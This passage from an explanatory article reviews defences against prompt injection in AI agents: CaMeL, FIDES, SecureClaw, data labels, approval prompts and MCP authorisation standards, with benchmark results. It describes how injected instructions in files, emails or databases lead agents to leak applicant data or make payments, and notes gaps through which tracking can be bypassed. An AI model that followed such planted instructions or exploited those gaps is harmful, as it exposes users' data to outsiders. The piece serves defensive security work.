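| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts differ because some runs didn't finish. Even without policies, CaMeL stopped about 99% of the attacks. In two-thirds of the pairs, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment during a task that only summarises past transactions.

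Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The policies may be more useful than this result suggests, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defense. An attacker who understood CaMeL would probably target a value that the plan already uses, such as Bob's address, and only the policies protect that value.

Two of the successful attacks occurred in one task, where the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could run any tool the file called for. The attacker could therefore control the agent's actions again through the file, even though the planner had never read it.

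Separating the planner from the data can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. The planner has to write code for a tool's output before that output exists, so it can't adapt to unexpected output as an ordinary agent would. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. They tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where one agent directs four others through multi-step professional tasks. With policies off, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. Stronger models therefore seem to lose less from the separation, but the banking results suggest that strict policies would increase the loss.

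CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. They also found that a program can leak a secret through which steps it runs, without copying the secret itself. These leaks weaken CaMeL's claim to a guarantee, although an outsider would find them hard to use because the planner writes the program before any untrusted text arrives.

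The researchers' own system has machine-checked proofs that its tracking works as intended. With GPT-5.2, its agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with all checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The system completes more tasks partly because the planner can declare in advance that the program may use a particular untrusted value. Both successful attacks used such an exception, and the system blocked the same attack when the researchers stopped the planner from making exceptions.

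### FIDES and yes-or-no answers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers that is more flexible than CaMeL. CaMeL's planner writes a whole program at the start, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time and can use some of what the agent has learned so far.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES hides the emails from its planner and has a separate model answer yes or no to whether they contain a request. The planner can safely read this answer because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. An outsider can still get a false meeting into the calendar,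 but can't make the planner email the user's files to someone.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which this rule prevents an accidental leak, with no attacker involved. Alex's agent is answering his emails. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to them, has asked about sales. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both emails, so the agent has to ask before sending it to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could reply without asking.

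Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent and none on FIDES with its policies enabled. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary planner with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
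| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary planner did badly with policies because reading one untrusted email made everything it did afterwards untrusted. FIDES completed more tasks in three of the four settings because it hid untrusted text. In the travel setting, the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text only made the work harder. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

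FIDES's step-by-step planning can use many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead, relative to the unprotected agent, of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

### When agents pass data to one another

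CaMeL can fail in a team of agents even if each agent has its own copy. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to also email the information to an outsider.

The database agent and the orchestrator kept the text away from their planners. But the orchestrator then put the summary into a sentence that told a third agent what to send. The third agent's planner treated the whole sentence, including the hidden order, as its user's instruction and wrote a program that sent the applicants' details to Julie and the outsider.

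The researchers' repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. In a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the repair. The benchmark may understate the weakness, since its attacks came from a test for single agents. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

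### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which data is trustworthy and what each tool may do with it. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users, and Willison says it makes him "deeply nervous". He has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

Microsoft has built a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to specify the format of the results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. This would be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools, which would also have to update the formats, functions and policies as the tools changed.

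Default settings can save much of this effort, but they may be wrong. GitHub's MCP server can label everything in a public project as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. This simple rule would help against an attack like GitLost, in which an agent copied private data into a public comment. But an employee might paste a customer's email into a private project, and the agent would then trust an outsider's text.

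Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets a label therefore removes the protection without getting an error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block many harmless actions until someone added the labels.

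### Approval prompts

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the user usually has to decide. CaMeL shows Nadia the same kind of prompt whether the address is Bob's or an outsider's, so the contract's safety depends on her answer.

People who see many such prompts tend to approve them without reading. Microsoft warns that routine approvals make users less vigilant, and CaMeL's designers name user fatigue as a limitation. Willison adds that even careful people slip, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. None of these sources measures how often users approve a harmful action. An agent that asked for approval 40 times a day would make 10,000 requests over 250 working days. If one of them came from an attacker, the user would have to spot it among the rest.

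Fewer and clearer prompts should help. Microsoft suggests asking the user only when it matters, for instance when an action would reveal data to someone new, and showing where the untrusted data came from. A prompt could show Nadia that the address isn't on her list and comes from an email that arrived today. She could then phone Bob on a number she already has, as a careful help desk calls an employee back.

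The system also has to make sure the agent does exactly what Nadia approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts this check in a separate program, the only one that can send email or take other outside actions. Each approval covers one exact request, including the recipient and the document version, and the agent can't reuse it. If the agent changes the recipient after Nadia approves the request, the program blocks it.

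SecureClaw also keeps sensitive documents away from the agent, which works from short summaries and reference numbers. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, 0.64% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 31.5% against an unprotected agent. It completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 70.1%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted. If Nadia approves the wrong address, SecureClaw will send the contract there.

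### Tasks that need broad access

Narrow credentials and fixed plans suit a request like Nadia's, which names the document and the source of the address. They work much less well for an instruction like "find out why the website is slow", because the agent may need logs, code and settings that nobody could list beforehand, and each discovery may change what it should look at next.

According to Costa and colleagues, about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks require steps that depend on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. For example, a bank customer who asks an agent to pay a bill deliberately lets the bill's contents determine the payment. A policy that forbids untrusted text from influencing payments must block this task, even if the bill is genuine.

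Better models can't recover all of these tasks. Garby and colleagues report that another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them, while CaMeL completed seven with its policies. TypeGuard's designers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". They suggest asking the user to confirm such actions, which brings back approval fatigue.

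An agent could start with little access and ask for more as it goes. This limits the damage from an attack early in the task. But an agent that believes a false error message may ask for the access the attacker needs and give a convincing reason. The person who grants access has to understand the task well enough to notice that the request is unjustified.

For this kind of work, a company may do better to restrict where the agent can send data than what it can read. The agent investigating the website could read all the logs and code but have no way to send anything outside the company. It then couldn't search the web for an unfamiliar error message, because the search could carry data out.

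### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

Companies have gone further with scoped credentials than with tracking where data comes from, partly because OAuth was already in wide use. MCP's rules draw on internet standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, including one that lets a program name the service a token is for. The July 2026 revision of MCP added six refinements to its authorisation rules, though the Agentic AI Foundation says none are fundamentally new. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says the revision turned lessons from earlier confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

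Not every MCP server meets these requirements. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow the standard without using tokens. WorkOS (2026) says that many developers still leave out the audience check, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest because it sells login software. Some projects are fixing this themselves. *ADR-005*, a design document for one open-source MCP server, records a decision to stop forwarding tokens and check their audience instead, even if the change breaks existing installations.

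Microsoft has started adding data labels to its products. It added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. GitHub Copilot CLI, the coding agent that leaked a password file in Adversa's test, also has experimental support, but only for some of the tools on GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft also wants to agree with other MCP developers on a standard format for labels and policies. Without one, an agent may not be able to interpret the labels that another company's tool attaches.

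NIST, the American standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project to show how companies could apply existing standards to agents. They list OAuth and MCP among the candidates and are also interested in tracking the sources of an agent's data. They ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The paper is a request for comments and sets no rules. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on NIST's next steps.
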